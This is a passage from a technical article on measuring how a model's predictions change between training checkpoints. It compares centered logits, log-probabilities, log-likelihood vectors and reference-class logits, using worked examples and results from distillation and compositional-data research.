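For checkpoints A and C, the KL divergence is 1.15 and the lowest probability is 0.090. The bounds on the squared distance are 2.3 and about 296, and its actual value is 8.

We can learn very little about language models from the upper bound. The probability floor can't be higher than $1/K$, so with $K = 50{,}000$ tokens the factor in front of the KL divergence is at least 23 million. In practice the factor is much larger, because real models give many tokens probabilities far below $1/K$.

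A two-class example from the proofs shows why some floor is necessary. Suppose one model gives a rare class the probability $\tau$ and another gives it $\tau^2$. With $\tau = 0.001$, the KL divergence is 0.0059 and the centered distance is 4.9. With $\tau = 0.000001$, the KL divergence drops to 0.000013, while the distance doubles to 9.8. Nielsen and colleagues show that the factor $1/\tau$ is unavoidable, apart from the logarithmic term, so a better proof would not help much.

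The centered distance does constrain the internal vectors. To compare these, Nielsen and colleagues use the mean canonical correlation, which is 1 when the internal vectors of one model are a linear transformation of the other's. For vectors with $m$ dimensions (here $m$ is not the common component), this correlation is at least

$$1 - \frac{d_{\text{logit}}^2}{m\,\mu_m},$$

where $\mu_m$ is the $m$-th largest eigenvalue of the covariance matrix of one model's centered logits. The guarantee is weak if the model barely uses one of its dimensions, because $\mu_m$ is then small. It also assumes more classes than dimensions, which is normal for language models but not for classifiers with few classes.

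### Matching logits in distillation

*Distillation* trains one network, the student, to imitate the outputs of another, the teacher. In the form Hinton, Vinyals and Dean introduced in 2015, the student minimizes the KL divergence from the teacher's predictions, usually after both sets of logits have been divided by a number $T$, the *temperature*. A higher temperature makes the predicted probabilities more even.

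Their paper assumed that the logits have zero mean for each input in order to show what happens at high temperatures. Let $z$ be the student's logits and $v$ the teacher's. The slope of the loss with respect to $z_k$ is the difference between the two softened probabilities, divided by $T$. When $T$ is large, $e^{z_k/T}$ is close to $1 + z_k/T$, and the slope becomes approximately

$$\frac{1}{K T^2}\big[ (Cz)_k - (Cv)_k \big].$$

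When the student's and teacher's logits each have zero mean, this becomes $(z_k - v_k)/(KT^2)$, which is proportional to the gradient of the squared distance between the logits. The assumption loses no generality because the softmax output doesn't depend on the means. High-temperature distillation therefore matches centered logits even if the logits are never explicitly centered. Minimizing the squared distance between raw logits would also train the student to match the teacher's mean logit for each input, which is arbitrary.

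Nielsen and colleagues compared the two objectives at ordinary temperature, with centered logits throughout. They trained some students on the KL divergence and others on the squared or absolute differences between centered logits. One dataset was CIFAR-100, which has photographs in 100 classes. Another, called SUB, has synthetic images of 33 bird species, each with one of 33 altered attributes, such as the colour of the breast. The SUB teachers learned both species and attributes, while the students had to match only the predictions for species. A simple linear classifier then tried to read the attribute from each student's internal vectors. The results are averages over five teachers with five students each:

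| Dataset and training objective | Accuracy on classes | Accuracy on attributes | KL divergence from teacher | Logit distance | Mean canonical correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100, KL | 0.480 | – | 1.29 | 23.5 | 0.515 |
| CIFAR-100, absolute | 0.492 | – | 1.33 | 17.0 | 0.767 |
| CIFAR-100, squared | 0.493 | – | 1.32 | 17.1 | 0.763 |
| SUB, KL | 0.929 | 0.055 | 0.645 | 373 | 0.417 |
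| SUB, absolute | 0.922 | 0.747 | 0.151 | 34.0 | 0.993 |
| SUB, squared | 0.919 | 0.724 | 0.173 | 32.0 | 0.994 |

The KL students named the species slightly better than the others did, but their internal vectors revealed almost nothing about the attributes. Guessing the attributes would give an accuracy of 0.03, and the teachers reached 0.923.

However, CIFAR-100 is the cleaner test of the theory. There, the KL students had the lowest KL divergence from the teacher but the largest logit distance, so which students were closest to the teacher depended on the measure. On new images from SUB, the KL students did worse on both measures. Part of their deficit on SUB may therefore come from how well each objective trains or generalizes, rather than from logit differences that the KL divergence doesn't detect.

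### Should improbable classes count equally?

The main objection to the centered distance is that it gives every class the same weight. A tenfold drop in probability lowers the log-probability by 2.3, whether the drop is from 0.5 to 0.05 or from one in a billion to one in ten billion. Language models have tens of thousands of tokens that are almost impossible in any given context, and together these can contribute more to the distance than the few plausible ones.

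Suppose a model has a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, and 49,000 of them together have 1% of the probability. Between two checkpoints, the logits of half of these improbable tokens rise by 0.1 and the logits of the other half fall by 0.1. The centered distance is 22, although the KL divergence is only about 0.00005. If instead a single token's logit rises by 5, its probability goes from 1% to 60%, but the centered distance is only 5.

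Improbable tokens also affect a likely token's centered logit, because they count toward the mean. If half the tokens in the vocabulary are very improbable and each of their logits falls by 1, the mean falls by 0.5. The correct token's centered logit then rises by 0.5, while its probability hardly changes. This effect can also influence measurements like those of Rushing and Nanda.

Hinton, Vinyals and Dean noted that a teacher's very negative logits could be mostly noise, because training does little to constrain them, but could also contain some of what the teacher has learned. The SUB results are evidence that these logits do contain some of that knowledge. The students could learn about the attributes only through the species scores, and those trained to match all the scores equally picked up most of the attribute information.

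Nielsen and colleagues describe the choice between the KL divergence and the logit distance as a trade-off. Unlikely classes have little effect on the KL divergence, so a student trained with it can miss structure in them. Those classes affect the logit distance more, but if they have no meaningful structure, the student can learn noise. Nielsen and colleagues used datasets with at most 100 classes and leave language models to future work, so their experiments don't show how much of the variation among 50,000 tokens is meaningful.

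The movement among improbable tokens may not all be noise. As Finlayson and colleagues point out, a language model's vocabulary usually has many more tokens than its internal vector has entries, so within one checkpoint the logits of improbable tokens depend on the same few thousand numbers as those of likely tokens. But each token's own row of weights also changes between checkpoints, and Adam gives rare tokens much larger updates relative to their gradients. Some of the movement could come from these updates and have little to do with how the model processes text.

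An analyst can at least measure how much these tokens contribute. The squared centered distance is a sum with one term per class, $(\delta_k - \bar\delta)^2$, where $\bar\delta$ is the mean of $\delta$. Summing the terms for tokens with probability below, say, one in a million at both checkpoints, then dividing by the full sum, gives their share. If that share is large, a distance that weights classes by their probability may lead to very different conclusions about the same training run.

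## What changes when log-probabilities are used instead?

Subtracting the log-partition from each logit removes the arbitrary constant, so checkpoints A and B, which make the same prediction, also have the same log-probabilities.

Distances between log-probabilities differ from distances between centered logits because log-probabilities, unlike centered logits, don't sum to zero over the classes. For A and B, the mean log-probability is −1.408. In a language model, distances between log-probabilities can be more than 200 times as large as those between centered logits.

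### The extra term in the distance

Let $u$ be the mean log-probability of an input over its $K$ classes:

$$u = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} \log p_k = m - \log Z.$$

Every log-probability is then the centered logit plus $u$, since $\log p_k = (z_k - m) + (m - \log Z)$. Between checkpoints $s$ and $t$, the log-probability of class $k$ changes by $(C\delta)_k + (u_s - u_t)$. As with raw logits, squaring these changes and adding them up leaves no cross term:

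$$\lVert \log p_s - \log p_t \rVert^2 = \lVert C\delta \rVert^2 + K (u_s - u_t)^2.$$

The formula for raw logits has the same form, with the common component $m$ in place of $u$, but $m$ can change while the prediction stays the same. The prediction determines $u$, so the log-probability distance is zero exactly when two checkpoints make the same predictions. This distance is never smaller than the centered distance.

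Checkpoints A and C assign the same three probabilities in opposite order, so their mean log-probabilities are equal, and the distance between them is 2.83 whether it is computed from centered logits or log-probabilities. A uniform prediction has a mean log-probability of −1.099, which is 0.309 higher than A's. Its squared centered distance from A is 2, and using log-probabilities adds $3 \times 0.309^2 = 0.287$.

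The mean log-probability $u$ measures confidence. It is highest, at $-\log K$, for a uniform prediction, and it falls as the probabilities of unlikely classes approach zero. *Scalable Best-of-N Selection for Large Language Models via Self-Certainty* (Kang, Zhao and Song, 2025) defines the *self-certainty* of a prediction as $-u - \log K$. This is the KL divergence between the uniform distribution and the prediction, with the expectation taken under the uniform distribution. The extra term in the distance is therefore $K$ times the squared change in self-certainty.

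Kang and colleagues sampled up to 64 answers per mathematics problem from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and selected the most confident one. With many samples, selecting by self-certainty gave correct answers more often than selecting by entropy or perplexity. The mean log-probability therefore carries some information about the quality of a model's output. But the experiment compared answers from a single model, so it doesn't show that $K$ is a sensible weight for this quantity when comparing checkpoints.

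### A model that is already certain

Suppose that one class's logit rises by $d$ between two checkpoints and all the other logits stay the same. The centered distance is $d\sqrt{1 - 1/K}$, or slightly less than $d$, whatever the class's initial probability $p$. The log-probability distance depends heavily on $p$, because the log-partition rises by

$$g = \log\left(1 - p + p e^{d}\right).$$

The class's own log-probability rises by $d - g$, and each of the other $K - 1$ log-probabilities falls by $g$. The squared distance is

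$$(d - g)^2 + (K - 1)\, g^2.$$

If the model is almost certain of the class, $g$ is close to $d$ and the distance is about $d\sqrt{K-1}$. If the class is still very improbable after the rise, $g$ is close to zero and the distance is about $d$. In the table, which uses $d = 1$, the centered distance is 0.95 in every row for 10 classes and 1.00 in every row for 50,000.

| Probability before | Probability after | KL divergence | Log-probability distance, $K = 10$ | Log-probability distance, $K = 50{,}000$ |
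|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 0.003 | 0.0007 | 1.00 | 1.07 |
| 0.01 | 0.027 | 0.0070 | 0.98 | 3.93 |
| 0.1 | 0.232 | 0.059 | 0.97 | 35.5 |
| 0.5 | 0.731 | 0.120 | 1.90 | 139 |
| 0.99 | 0.996 | 0.0037 | 2.98 | 222 |

With ten classes, the two distances differ by a factor of about three at most, but with 50,000 they agree only if the class is very improbable. At an initial probability of 0.26%, the squared log-probability distance is already twice the squared centered distance. The log-probability distance can also depart far from the KL divergence. In the last two rows, going from 0.99 to 0.996 produces a larger log-probability distance than going from 0.5 to 0.731, although its KL divergence is about 33 times smaller.

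Both distances describe the change correctly. When the model is almost certain, raising the top logit by 1 makes each of the other 49,999 tokens about 2.7 times less probable, and the log-probability distance adds up all of those drops. The centered distance is small because only the top token's lead over the other tokens has changed, while the ratios among those tokens have stayed the same.

Growing confidence on tokens the model already predicts well can therefore make up nearly all of a log-probability distance between points in training. One can check for this by computing the two terms of the formula separately, which requires only a full set of log-probabilities. The same check is useful for raw logits from a run with z-loss, which are close to log-probabilities if the penalty has kept the log-partition near zero.

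### Keeping only the observed token

With 512 texts of 1,024 tokens and a vocabulary of 50,000, storing log-probabilities for the whole vocabulary takes 26 billion numbers per checkpoint, or about 105 gigabytes in 32-bit precision. Storing only the log-probability of the token that actually comes next in the text reduces this to 524,288 numbers, or about 2 megabytes. Each of these is minus the cross-entropy loss at its position, so it is already shift-invariant.

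Keeping only the observed log-probability discards all information about how the model divides the remaining probability. *The Probabilistic Structure of Large Language Models* (2026) calls the logarithmic loss "local" because it depends only on the probability given to the event that occurred. For example, if the correct answer is "cat", two checkpoints might give cat, dog and bird the probabilities 0.5, 0.4, 0.1 and 0.5, 0.1, 0.4. The observed log-probability is −0.693 for both, so the distance between them is zero, while the centered distance is 1.96. Other probe inputs, such as similar pictures that do show a dog, may reveal the difference.

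The compact version also responds differently to growing confidence: the compact distance barely changes where the model was right, but changes a lot where it was wrong. In the last row of the table, the observed token's log-probability rises by only 0.006 if it is the top token, and falls by 0.994 if it is a different one.

Saving only the observed token's raw logit at each position isn't enough to tell whether the prediction improved. If the logit rises from 7 to 9, the prediction may have improved, or the arbitrary constant added to every logit at that position may have grown by 2. Centering the logit requires the mean over all classes, and converting it to a log-probability requires the log-partition, neither of which can be computed from one logit. Subtracting the average over all positions doesn't remove the constant, because it differs from position to position. Saving the mean logit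 and the log-partition as well adds only two numbers per position and is enough to recover both the centered logit and the log-probability of the observed token.

### Log-likelihood vectors

A text's *log-likelihood* under a model is the sum of the log-probabilities the model assigns to the text's tokens. In *Mapping 1,000+ Language Models via the Log-Likelihood Vector*, Oyama, Yamagiwa and colleagues (2025) describe each model by its log-likelihoods on a fixed set of texts. They computed these *log-likelihood vectors* for 1,018 models on 10,000 texts averaging 972 bytes. Each text contributes one number however a model splits it into tokens, so models with different vocabularies fit into the same matrix.

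The method also works for checkpoints. *Establishing a Scale for Kullback-Leibler Divergence in Language Models Across Various Settings* (Kishino, Takase and colleagues, 2025) applies it to the Pythia models, and *Domain Mixture Design via Log-Likelihood Differences for Aligning Language Models* (2026) uses it to follow the training of a small GPT-style model. The second paper also uses an even shorter version with 17 numbers per checkpoint, each the mean log-likelihood of one kind of text, such as computer code or medical articles.

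Oyama, Yamagiwa and colleagues preprocess the matrix by *double centering*. They first subtract each row's mean over the texts and then each column's mean over the models. When the rows are checkpoints, the second step is checkpoint-mean removal, which doesn't affect distances. The first step does affect them. If $\ell_i$ is the log-likelihood vector of model $i$, $\bar\ell_i$ its mean over the $N$ texts and $q_i$ the double-centered vector, then

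$$\lVert \ell_i - \ell_j \rVert^2 = \lVert q_i - q_j \rVert^2 + N(\bar\ell_i - \bar\ell_j)^2.$$

This formula resembles the earlier ones, but its means are over texts rather than classes. Log-likelihoods have no arbitrary constant to remove. The mean $\bar\ell_i$ is the negative of the model's average loss per text, so subtracting it removes the difference in average loss between two models, which for checkpoints is what training is meant to change.

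One reason for subtracting it anyway is that it removes any error that shifts all of a model's log-likelihoods equally. It also leads to an estimate of the KL divergence between the models' distributions over whole texts:

$$2\,\mathrm{KL}(p_i, p_j) \approx \operatorname{Var}\big(\ell_i(x) - \ell_j(x)\big) \approx \frac{1}{N}\lVert q_i - q_j \rVert^2.$$

This KL divergence is an average over texts generated by model $i$, so estimating it directly requires generating text with every model, whereas estimating the variance requires only the fixed texts. The approximation assumes that both models are close to the distribution the fixed texts came from.

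### Three ways to center log-likelihoods

*Language Model Maps for Prompt-Response Distributions via Log-Likelihood Vectors* (Oyama, Takase and Shimodaira, 2026), a follow-up on responses to prompts, works out what centering does to these distances. Let $r(x, y) = \log p_i(y|x) - \log p_j(y|x)$ be the difference between two models' log-likelihoods for response $y$ to prompt $x$. Let $\mu(x)$ be its average over responses to $x$, $\mu$ its average over all prompts and responses, and $V$ the variance of $\mu(x)$ across prompts. All averages are taken under the distribution that produced the data.

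Without centering, the average squared difference is $\mathbb{E}[r^2]$. *Global centering* subtracts each model's mean over all prompts and responses, which leaves $\operatorname{Var}(r)$. *Per-prompt centering* subtracts a separate mean for each prompt, which leaves the average variance within a prompt, $\mathbb{E}_x[\operatorname{Var}(r \mid x)]$. Two identities connect them:

$$\mathbb{E}[r^2] = \operatorname{Var}(r) + \mu^2, \qquad \operatorname{Var}(r) = \mathbb{E}_x[\operatorname{Var}(r \mid x)] + V.$$

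These results are exact for any two models. For example, suppose there are two prompts, each with two equally likely responses, and $r$ is 3 and 1 for the first prompt and 1 and −1 for the second. The average of $r^2$ is 3. The overall mean of $r$ is 1, so global centering lowers the average square to 2. The prompt means are 2 and 0, with a variance of 1, so per-prompt centering lowers it further, to 1.

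When both models are close to the data distribution $p_0$, the choice hardly matters. Write $d_i = \log p_i - \log p_0$ for the difference between model $i$ and the data, and suppose it has a small typical size $\lambda$. The probabilities of all responses to a prompt sum to one, so the average of $e^{d_i}$ under $p_0$ is exactly 1. Expanding the exponential gives

$$\mathbb{E}[d_i \mid x] \approx -\tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathbb{E}[d_i^2 \mid x].$$

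Positive and negative differences nearly cancel, so their mean is of order $\lambda^2$. Centering removes $\mu^2$ and $V$, which are squares of such means and therefore of order $\lambda^4$. The distances are of order $\lambda^2$, so all three versions equal twice the KL divergence up to an error of order $\lambda^3$.

In an example with one prompt and two responses, the agreement is close when the models are similar but not when they are far apart. The data and model $j$ both give each response a probability of 0.5. If model $i$ gives them 0.55 and 0.45, the mean squared difference in log-probabilities is 0.01009 without centering and 0.01007 with it, and twice the KL divergence is 0.01002. If model $i$ gives them 0.95 and 0.05, the mean squared differences are 2.86 and 2.17, while twice the KL divergence is 0.99 in one direction and 1.66 in the other.

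The removed terms can be large away from the data distribution. The mean $\mu(x)$ is the difference between the two models' KL divergences from the data on prompt $x$. Global centering removes the overall difference in fit, and per-prompt centering also removes the information about which prompts each model fits better. Between an early and a late checkpoint, both kinds of information could be a large part of what the network has learned.

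How much this matters for real models is unknown. Oyama, Takase and Shimodaira state that they did not compare the three schemes empirically. They drew their maps from uncentered vectors and used global centering for their KL estimates. They never used per-prompt centering, which requires at least two responses per prompt. Their data had one response per prompt.

Since all of these operations go by the name of centering, it helps to set them side by side:

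| Operation | What the mean runs over | What it removes from distances |
|---|---|---|
| Per-input centering of logits | All classes, for one input and one checkpoint | The arbitrary constant |
| Global centering of log-likelihoods | All texts or responses, for one model | The difference in average log-likelihood |
| Per-prompt centering of log-likelihoods | The responses to one prompt, for one model | The difference in average log-likelihood on each prompt |
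| Checkpoint-mean removal | All checkpoints, for one column | Nothing |

### How well do log-likelihood distances track KL divergence?

Oyama, Takase and Shimodaira tested the globally centered version against KL divergences estimated by sampling. They had each model write one response to every prompt, then averaged the difference between the two models' log-likelihoods over those responses. Because the vector distance is the same in both directions, they also averaged the sampled KL divergence over the two directions.

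The rank correlation between the two measures was 0.94 for eight instruction-tuned models and 10,000 prompts, where 1 would mean that they rank all pairs of models in the same order. It was 0.83 for a more varied set of 24 models and 1,000 prompts. Within that larger set, it was 0.91 for pairs from the same model family and 0.78 for pairs from different families, as one would expect if the approximation works best for similar models.

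These results support using the distances to rank pairs of models, but a rank correlation doesn't test whether the estimated values have the right size. The experiments also used only finished models. Checkpoints from one run are closely related, which should help the approximation, but it is poorly justified for a checkpoint from the first few steps, which is far from the distribution of real text.

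Oyama, Yamagiwa and colleagues also use a vector with one log-probability per token of a single text, and subtract its mean over the text's positions. The models must share a vocabulary, as checkpoints of one run normally do. When they compared Llama-2-7b with its chat version on 10,000 texts, the squared distance between the vectors had a Pearson correlation of 0.893 with the KL divergence, computed exactly at each position. The derivation linking the two quantities assumes that the expected log-ratio between the models is the same at every position. In practice it varies, so the distance tends to overestimate the KL divergence.

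### Very low values

Log-probabilities have no lower limit, so a few extremely improbable texts or tokens can dominate a squared distance. Oyama, Yamagiwa and colleagues therefore clip the lowest 2% of values in the matrix, raising them to the second percentile. Oyama, Takase and Shimodaira do the same.

When the rows are checkpoints, this clipping rule can remove the differences between some of them. In a matrix of 100 checkpoints, 2% of the entries would fill two rows. If all the log-likelihoods from the first two checkpoints were lower than all the later ones, clipping would set both rows to the same constant and the distance between them to zero. The threshold also depends on which checkpoints are in the matrix, so adding earlier ones can change the distances between later ones.

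Kishino and colleagues clipped the lowest 2% and also removed the 300 of their 10,000 texts whose log-likelihood jumped most between consecutive checkpoints after the warm-up phase. The most extreme was a meaningless, repetitive string of symbols. They assumed that models change smoothly from one checkpoint to the next. In a study of sudden changes, the same filter could remove the texts that show them.

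Full-vocabulary log-probabilities can be minus infinity if a program computes the probabilities first, because 32-bit arithmetic rounds probabilities below about $10^{-45}$ to zero. Subtracting the log-partition directly from the logits avoids this. *How Do Uncertainty Estimators Align with Hallucination Occurrence in LLMs?* (2026) computes self-certainty only over tokens with a finite log-probability. Doing the same for distances between checkpoints is risky, because the set of tokens with finite log-probabilities can differ from one checkpoint to the next. Clipping log-probabilities at a minimum value raises some and not others, so centering the clipped values no longer gives the centered logits. An analyst who wants both clipped values and centered logits can center first and keep an unclipped copy.

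## What changes when one class serves as the reference?

Subtracting one class's logit from all of an input's logits also removes the arbitrary constant, because every logit contains it. The class whose logit we subtract is the *reference*, and the results are *reference-class logits*. With "bird" as the reference, checkpoint A's logits stay at 2, 1, 0, and checkpoint B's logits of 7, 6, 5 also become 2, 1, 0.

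Each reference-class logit compares just two classes. If $r$ is the reference, then

$$z_k - z_r = \log \frac{p_k}{p_r},$$

which is the *log-odds* of class $k$ against class $r$. Checkpoint A's value of 2 for "cat" means that the network considers a cat $e^2 = 7.39$ times as probable as a bird. A centered logit is harder to read, because it compares a class with the geometric mean of all $K$ probabilities. But distances between reference-class logits depend on the choice of reference, and in a language model this choice can change a distance more than 200-fold.

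### Baseline categories and additive log-ratios

Statisticians have long used a reference class in *multinomial logistic regression*, which predicts a class from a weighted sum of input variables. Adding the same vector to every class's weights leaves the probabilities unchanged, so the data can't determine all $K$ sets of weights. Statisticians usually fix the weights of one class, the *baseline category*, at zero. The other $K - 1$ sets then describe log-odds against the baseline.

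In compositional data analysis, the same operation is the *additive log-ratio transform*, which takes the logarithm of each share's ratio to a reference share. *Compositional Data Analysis of Microbiome and Any-Omics Datasets* (Greenacre, Martínez-Álvaro and Blasco, 2021) traces it to Aitchison's earliest work on the subject. Putting a zero back in the reference's place and then applying softmax inverts the transform.

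*Estimators from Convex Geometries of the Simplex* shows that when class $r$ is the reference, the log-partition of the logits is $-\log p_r$. For checkpoint A with "bird" as the reference, the log-partition is 2.408, so the probability of "bird" is $e^{-2.408} \approx 0.090$. If the reference is the correct class, the log-partition is the cross-entropy loss.

### A moving reference inflates every distance

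Let $\gamma = C\delta$ be the change in an input's centered logits between two checkpoints. The reference-class logit of class $k$ changes by $\gamma_k - \gamma_r$. Squaring these changes and adding them up gives

$$\sum_{k} (\gamma_k - \gamma_r)^2 = \lVert\gamma\rVert^2 - 2\gamma_r \sum_k \gamma_k + K\gamma_r^2 = \lVert \gamma \rVert^2 + K \gamma_r^2,$$

because the entries of $\gamma$ sum to zero. Nielsen and colleagues derive this formula in their proofs. The squared reference-class distance is the squared centered distance plus $K$ times the squared change in the reference's own centered logit. It equals the squared centered distance only if that logit stays the same.

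Checkpoints A and C have a squared centered distance of 8. With "dog" as the reference, the squared distance is also 8, because the centered logit for "dog" is 0 at both checkpoints. With "cat" or "bird" as the reference, it is 20, because the reference's centered logit changes by 2, which adds $3 \times 2^2 = 12$.

The extra term grows with the number of classes. Suppose that one class's logit rises by 1 and all the others stay fixed:

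| Squared distance | $K = 10$ | $K = 50{,}000$ |
|---|---|---|
| Centered logits | 0.9 | 1.0 |
| Reference-class logits, reference is another class | 1 | 1 |
| Reference-class logits, reference is the rising class | 9 | 49,999 |

In the last row, the reference-class logit of every other class falls by 1, so a single change contributes to the distance once for each of those 9 or 49,999 classes.

A fixed reference can also give some inputs far more weight than others. Suppose a probe set has equal numbers of pictures from ten classes, and training raises the correct class's logit by 1 on every picture. If "airplane" is the reference, each airplane picture adds 9 to the squared distance and every other picture adds 1. Airplanes are a tenth of the pictures but account for half of the squared distance.

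### The average over all references

Averaging the squared distance over all $K$ possible references gives a simple result:

$$\frac{1}{K}\sum_{r} \left( \lVert\gamma\rVert^2 + K\gamma_r^2 \right) = \lVert\gamma\rVert^2 + \sum_r \gamma_r^2 = 2\lVert\gamma\rVert^2.$$

Nielsen and colleagues prove that the squared distance, averaged over the choice of reference class, is exactly twice the squared centered distance. They point out that this is a version of the familiar fact that the squared difference between two independent draws from a distribution is, on average, twice its variance. For checkpoints A and C, the three references give 20, 8 and 20, with an average of 16.

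The factor of two is an average, and individual references can be far from it. In the example with 50,000 classes, 49,999 references give a squared distance of 1 and the remaining one gives 49,999. For a given input and pair of checkpoints, fewer than one reference in ten can add more than ten times the squared centered distance. A class chosen at random is therefore unlikely to cause extreme inflation on a particular input, but the correct class is a riskier choice because its logit is among those training changes most.

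### Two ways to recover the centered distance

Reference-class logits contain all the information in the prediction, so the inflation comes only from how we measure distance. *Lecture notes 11*, from a short course on compositional data, describes additive log-ratios as coordinates along oblique axes and advises against computing ordinary Euclidean distances from them. "Cat against bird" and "dog against bird" both involve the bird logit, so their directions in logit space, $(1, 0, -1)$ and $(0, 1, -1)$, meet at 60 degrees. The Euclidean formula treats them as perpendicular.

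One repair is to change the inner product. Williams, Yeom-Song and colleagues (2025), in *Simplex-to-Euclidean Bijections for Categorical Flow Matching*, write the inner product behind the Aitchison distance as the ordinary product of two vectors of log-probabilities, minus the product of their sums divided by $K$. Reference-class logits differ from log-probabilities by one constant per input, which this inner product ignores, so they can take the log-probabilities' place. The reference's entry is zero and drops out of every sum. If $a$ holds the changes in the other $K - 1$ entries, the squared centered distance is

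$$a^\top \Big( I - \frac{1}{K}\mathbf 1\mathbf 1^\top \Big) a = \sum_k a_k^2 - \frac{1}{K}\Big(\sum_k a_k\Big)^2.$$

With "bird" as the reference, the other two entries change by −4 and −2 between A and C. The formula gives $20 - 36/3 = 8$, the correct value. The divisor must be $K$, even though only $K - 1$ entries remain. Dividing by 2 would remove a real change in how "bird" compares with the other two classes and give 2.

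The other repair is to use perpendicular axes from the start. *Isometric log-ratio coordinates* are $K - 1$ numbers whose ordinary Euclidean distance equals the centered distance. A common version, which Williams and colleagues use, is

$$y_i = \frac{z_1 + \dots + z_i - i\,z_{i+1}}{\sqrt{i(i+1)}}, \qquad i = 1, \dots, K - 1.$$

The weights in each coordinate sum to zero, so the arbitrary constant cancels and the formula works on raw logits. For three classes, the first coordinate compares "cat" with "dog", and the second compares the mean of those two with "bird". Checkpoints A and B both have coordinates 0.707 and 1.225, while C has −0.707 and −1.225. The squared distance from A to C is $2 + 6 = 8$. Reordering the classes changes the coordinates but not the distances.

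These coordinates are no better than centered logits for measuring distances, but they have no redundant column. As Tang, Nordhausen and colleagues (2026) explain in *A critical comparison of handling zeros in high-dimensional compositional count data*, centered logits always sum to zero, so their covariance matrix has no inverse, and some statistical methods need that inverse. But most of these coordinates mix many classes and are hard to interpret.

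Researchers can use both forms for different purposes. Tomašević, Golino and Christensen (2026), in *A Latent Oscillator Measurement Model to Simulate Emotional-Expression Score Dynamics in Video*, analysed a classifier's scores for eleven emotions, with the scores in each video frame summing to one. They used centered log-ratios for statistics on single emotions and isometric coordinates for statistics on all eleven together.

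### Which class should be the reference?

Using ordinary distances between reference-class logits requires a reference class whose centered logit barely changes. A fixed class in an image classifier rarely qualifies, because it is the correct answer for some probe inputs.

In a language model, even a rare token that is almost never correct can add substantially to the squared distance when it serves as the reference. A typical rare token's centered logit may change little, because most tokens are improbable in any given context and the mean logit largely follows them. But with a vocabulary of 50,000, a change of 0.1 in the reference's centered logit on one input adds 500 to the squared distance. Adam's relatively large updates to rare tokens make such changes more likely.

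If the reference is each input's correct class $c$, the reference-class logit $z_k - z_c$ is the negative of the *margin* $z_c - z_k$, which measures how far the correct class is ahead of class $k$. The reference varies between inputs but is the same at every checkpoint, so the transform is still linear. This choice inflates distances the most when training mainly raises the correct class's logit. In the example above, the squared distance is then $K$ times the squared centered distance. These distances are useful for studying how the margins changed, but they aren't a neutral measure of how the whole prediction changed.

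Unlike a fixed reference class, the top-ranked class can change between checkpoints. Many programs subtract the largest logit before exponentiating to avoid overflow, so logits saved after that step already use the top-ranked class as the reference. This subtraction removes the arbitrary constant, and the squared distance between two checkpoints is then the squared centered distance plus $K$ times the squared change in the largest centered logit.

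However, the transform is no longer linear. Suppose the logits move in a straight line from checkpoint A to checkpoint C. The centered logits also follow a straight line, of length 2.83. With the top-ranked class as the reference, the path has length 4.47 and turns by about 102 degrees where "bird" overtakes "cat". The turn could look like a sudden change in training, although the logits changed at a constant rate. Keeping all $K$ columns is also important, because the zero moves to another column when the top class changes.

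### The case for additive log-ratios

Some statisticians think the objections to additive log-ratios are overstated. Aitchison himself, in a 2008 lecture that Greenacre and colleagues quote, recommended them because he thought the ease of interpreting a ratio of two components far outweighed the distortion of distances. Greenacre and colleagues tested how large that distortion is in practice by using each component in turn as the reference and comparing the resulting arrangement of samples with the exact one, based on centered log-ratios. They measured the match with the *Procrustes correlation*, which is 1 if the two arrangements match perfectly after shifting, rotating and rescaling.

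| Data | Samples | Components | Procrustes correlation with the chosen reference | Squared mismatch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microbial genes in rabbits | 89 | 3,937 | 0.9991 | 0.2% |
| RNA transcripts in mice | 28 | 3,147 | 0.9974 | 0.5% |
| Chemical signals from cows' rumens | 211 | 127 | 0.9902 | 2.0% |

In random subsets of the mouse data, the best match generally improved as the number of transcripts available as references grew. *GeoCoDA* (2023), a guide to analysing the chemistry of rocks, ranks the elements in the same way and chooses zirconium as the reference.

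Greenacre and colleagues also prefer a reference whose share of the total hardly varies, because each log-ratio then behaves like the logarithm of its numerator. This second criterion can conflict with the first. In the cow data, the component with the most stable share reached a correlation of only 0.944, a squared mismatch of 11%.

The inflation formula helps explain this conflict. If the reference class's log-probability never changes, the reference-class logits equal the log-probabilities plus a constant. Distances between these logits then equal distances between log-probabilities, which include a term for changes in the mean log-probability. Reference-class distances match the centered distances only if the reference class's centered logit is stable.

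It is unclear how well these results carry over to checkpoints. A vocabulary of 50,000 tokens offers many candidate references, but each sample in these datasets is a single composition, while a row of the output matrix contains a composition for every probe input. A token that is stable on one input may move a lot on another. Outliers in the reference also affect every ratio, as Tang and colleagues warn. An analyst could choose a separate reference for each input, as long as it is the same at every checkpoint. But finding the most stable one requires the centered logits, which already give exact distances. Greenacre and colleagues recommend trying their approach first on data with many components, but don't claim it always works.

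### Working with only some of the tokens

Reference-class logits have a clear advantage when the log-probabilities of some tokens are missing, because each one is a log-ratio that requires only two log-probabilities, while a centered logit requires all $K$. If a file contains log-probabilities for the same 1,000 tokens at every checkpoint, all the log-ratios among those tokens can be computed exactly.

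In *Better Language Model Inversion by Compactly Representing Next-Token Distributions*, Nazir, Finlayson and colleagues (2025) use reference-class logits to compress a language model's output. The final layer computes each logit as $w_k \cdot h$, where $h$ is an internal vector, so subtracting the reference logit gives $(w_k - w_r) \cdot h$, which is also linear in $h$. If $h$ has $D$ entries, then $D$ reference-class logits determine it up to a linear transformation, provided that the differences $w_k - w_r$ are linearly independent. Computing these logits takes $D + 1$ log-probabilities, including the reference's. For GPT-3.5 Turbo, they estimate that about 4,600 log-probabilities are needed instead of 100,277, based on an earlier estimate of $D$.

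The method reconstructs hidden prompts from the compressed outputs. Using the output from a single generation step, it exactly recovered 27.0% of the prompts given to Llama 2, compared with 26.6% for an earlier method that used the full vocabulary. The compression therefore seems to lose little useful information. A random set of $D + 100$ tokens worked better than the first $D$, probably because some of the first tokens have nearly linearly dependent rows of weights.

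The storage savings could be large for a checkpoint study. With $D = 768$ and 512 texts of 1,024 tokens, 769 log-probabilities per position take about 1.6 gigabytes per checkpoint, compared with 105 gigabytes for a vocabulary of 50,000. If the final layer's weights at each checkpoint are also available, all the centered logits can be reconstructed, although saving $h$ directly would be simpler. Without those weights, the saved tokens don't determine distances over the full vocabulary, because the rows for the missing tokens also change during training. The corrected inner product still gives the exact centered distance among the saved tokens if $K$ is replaced by the number of saved tokens.

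## How does each choice change the principal components across checkpoints?

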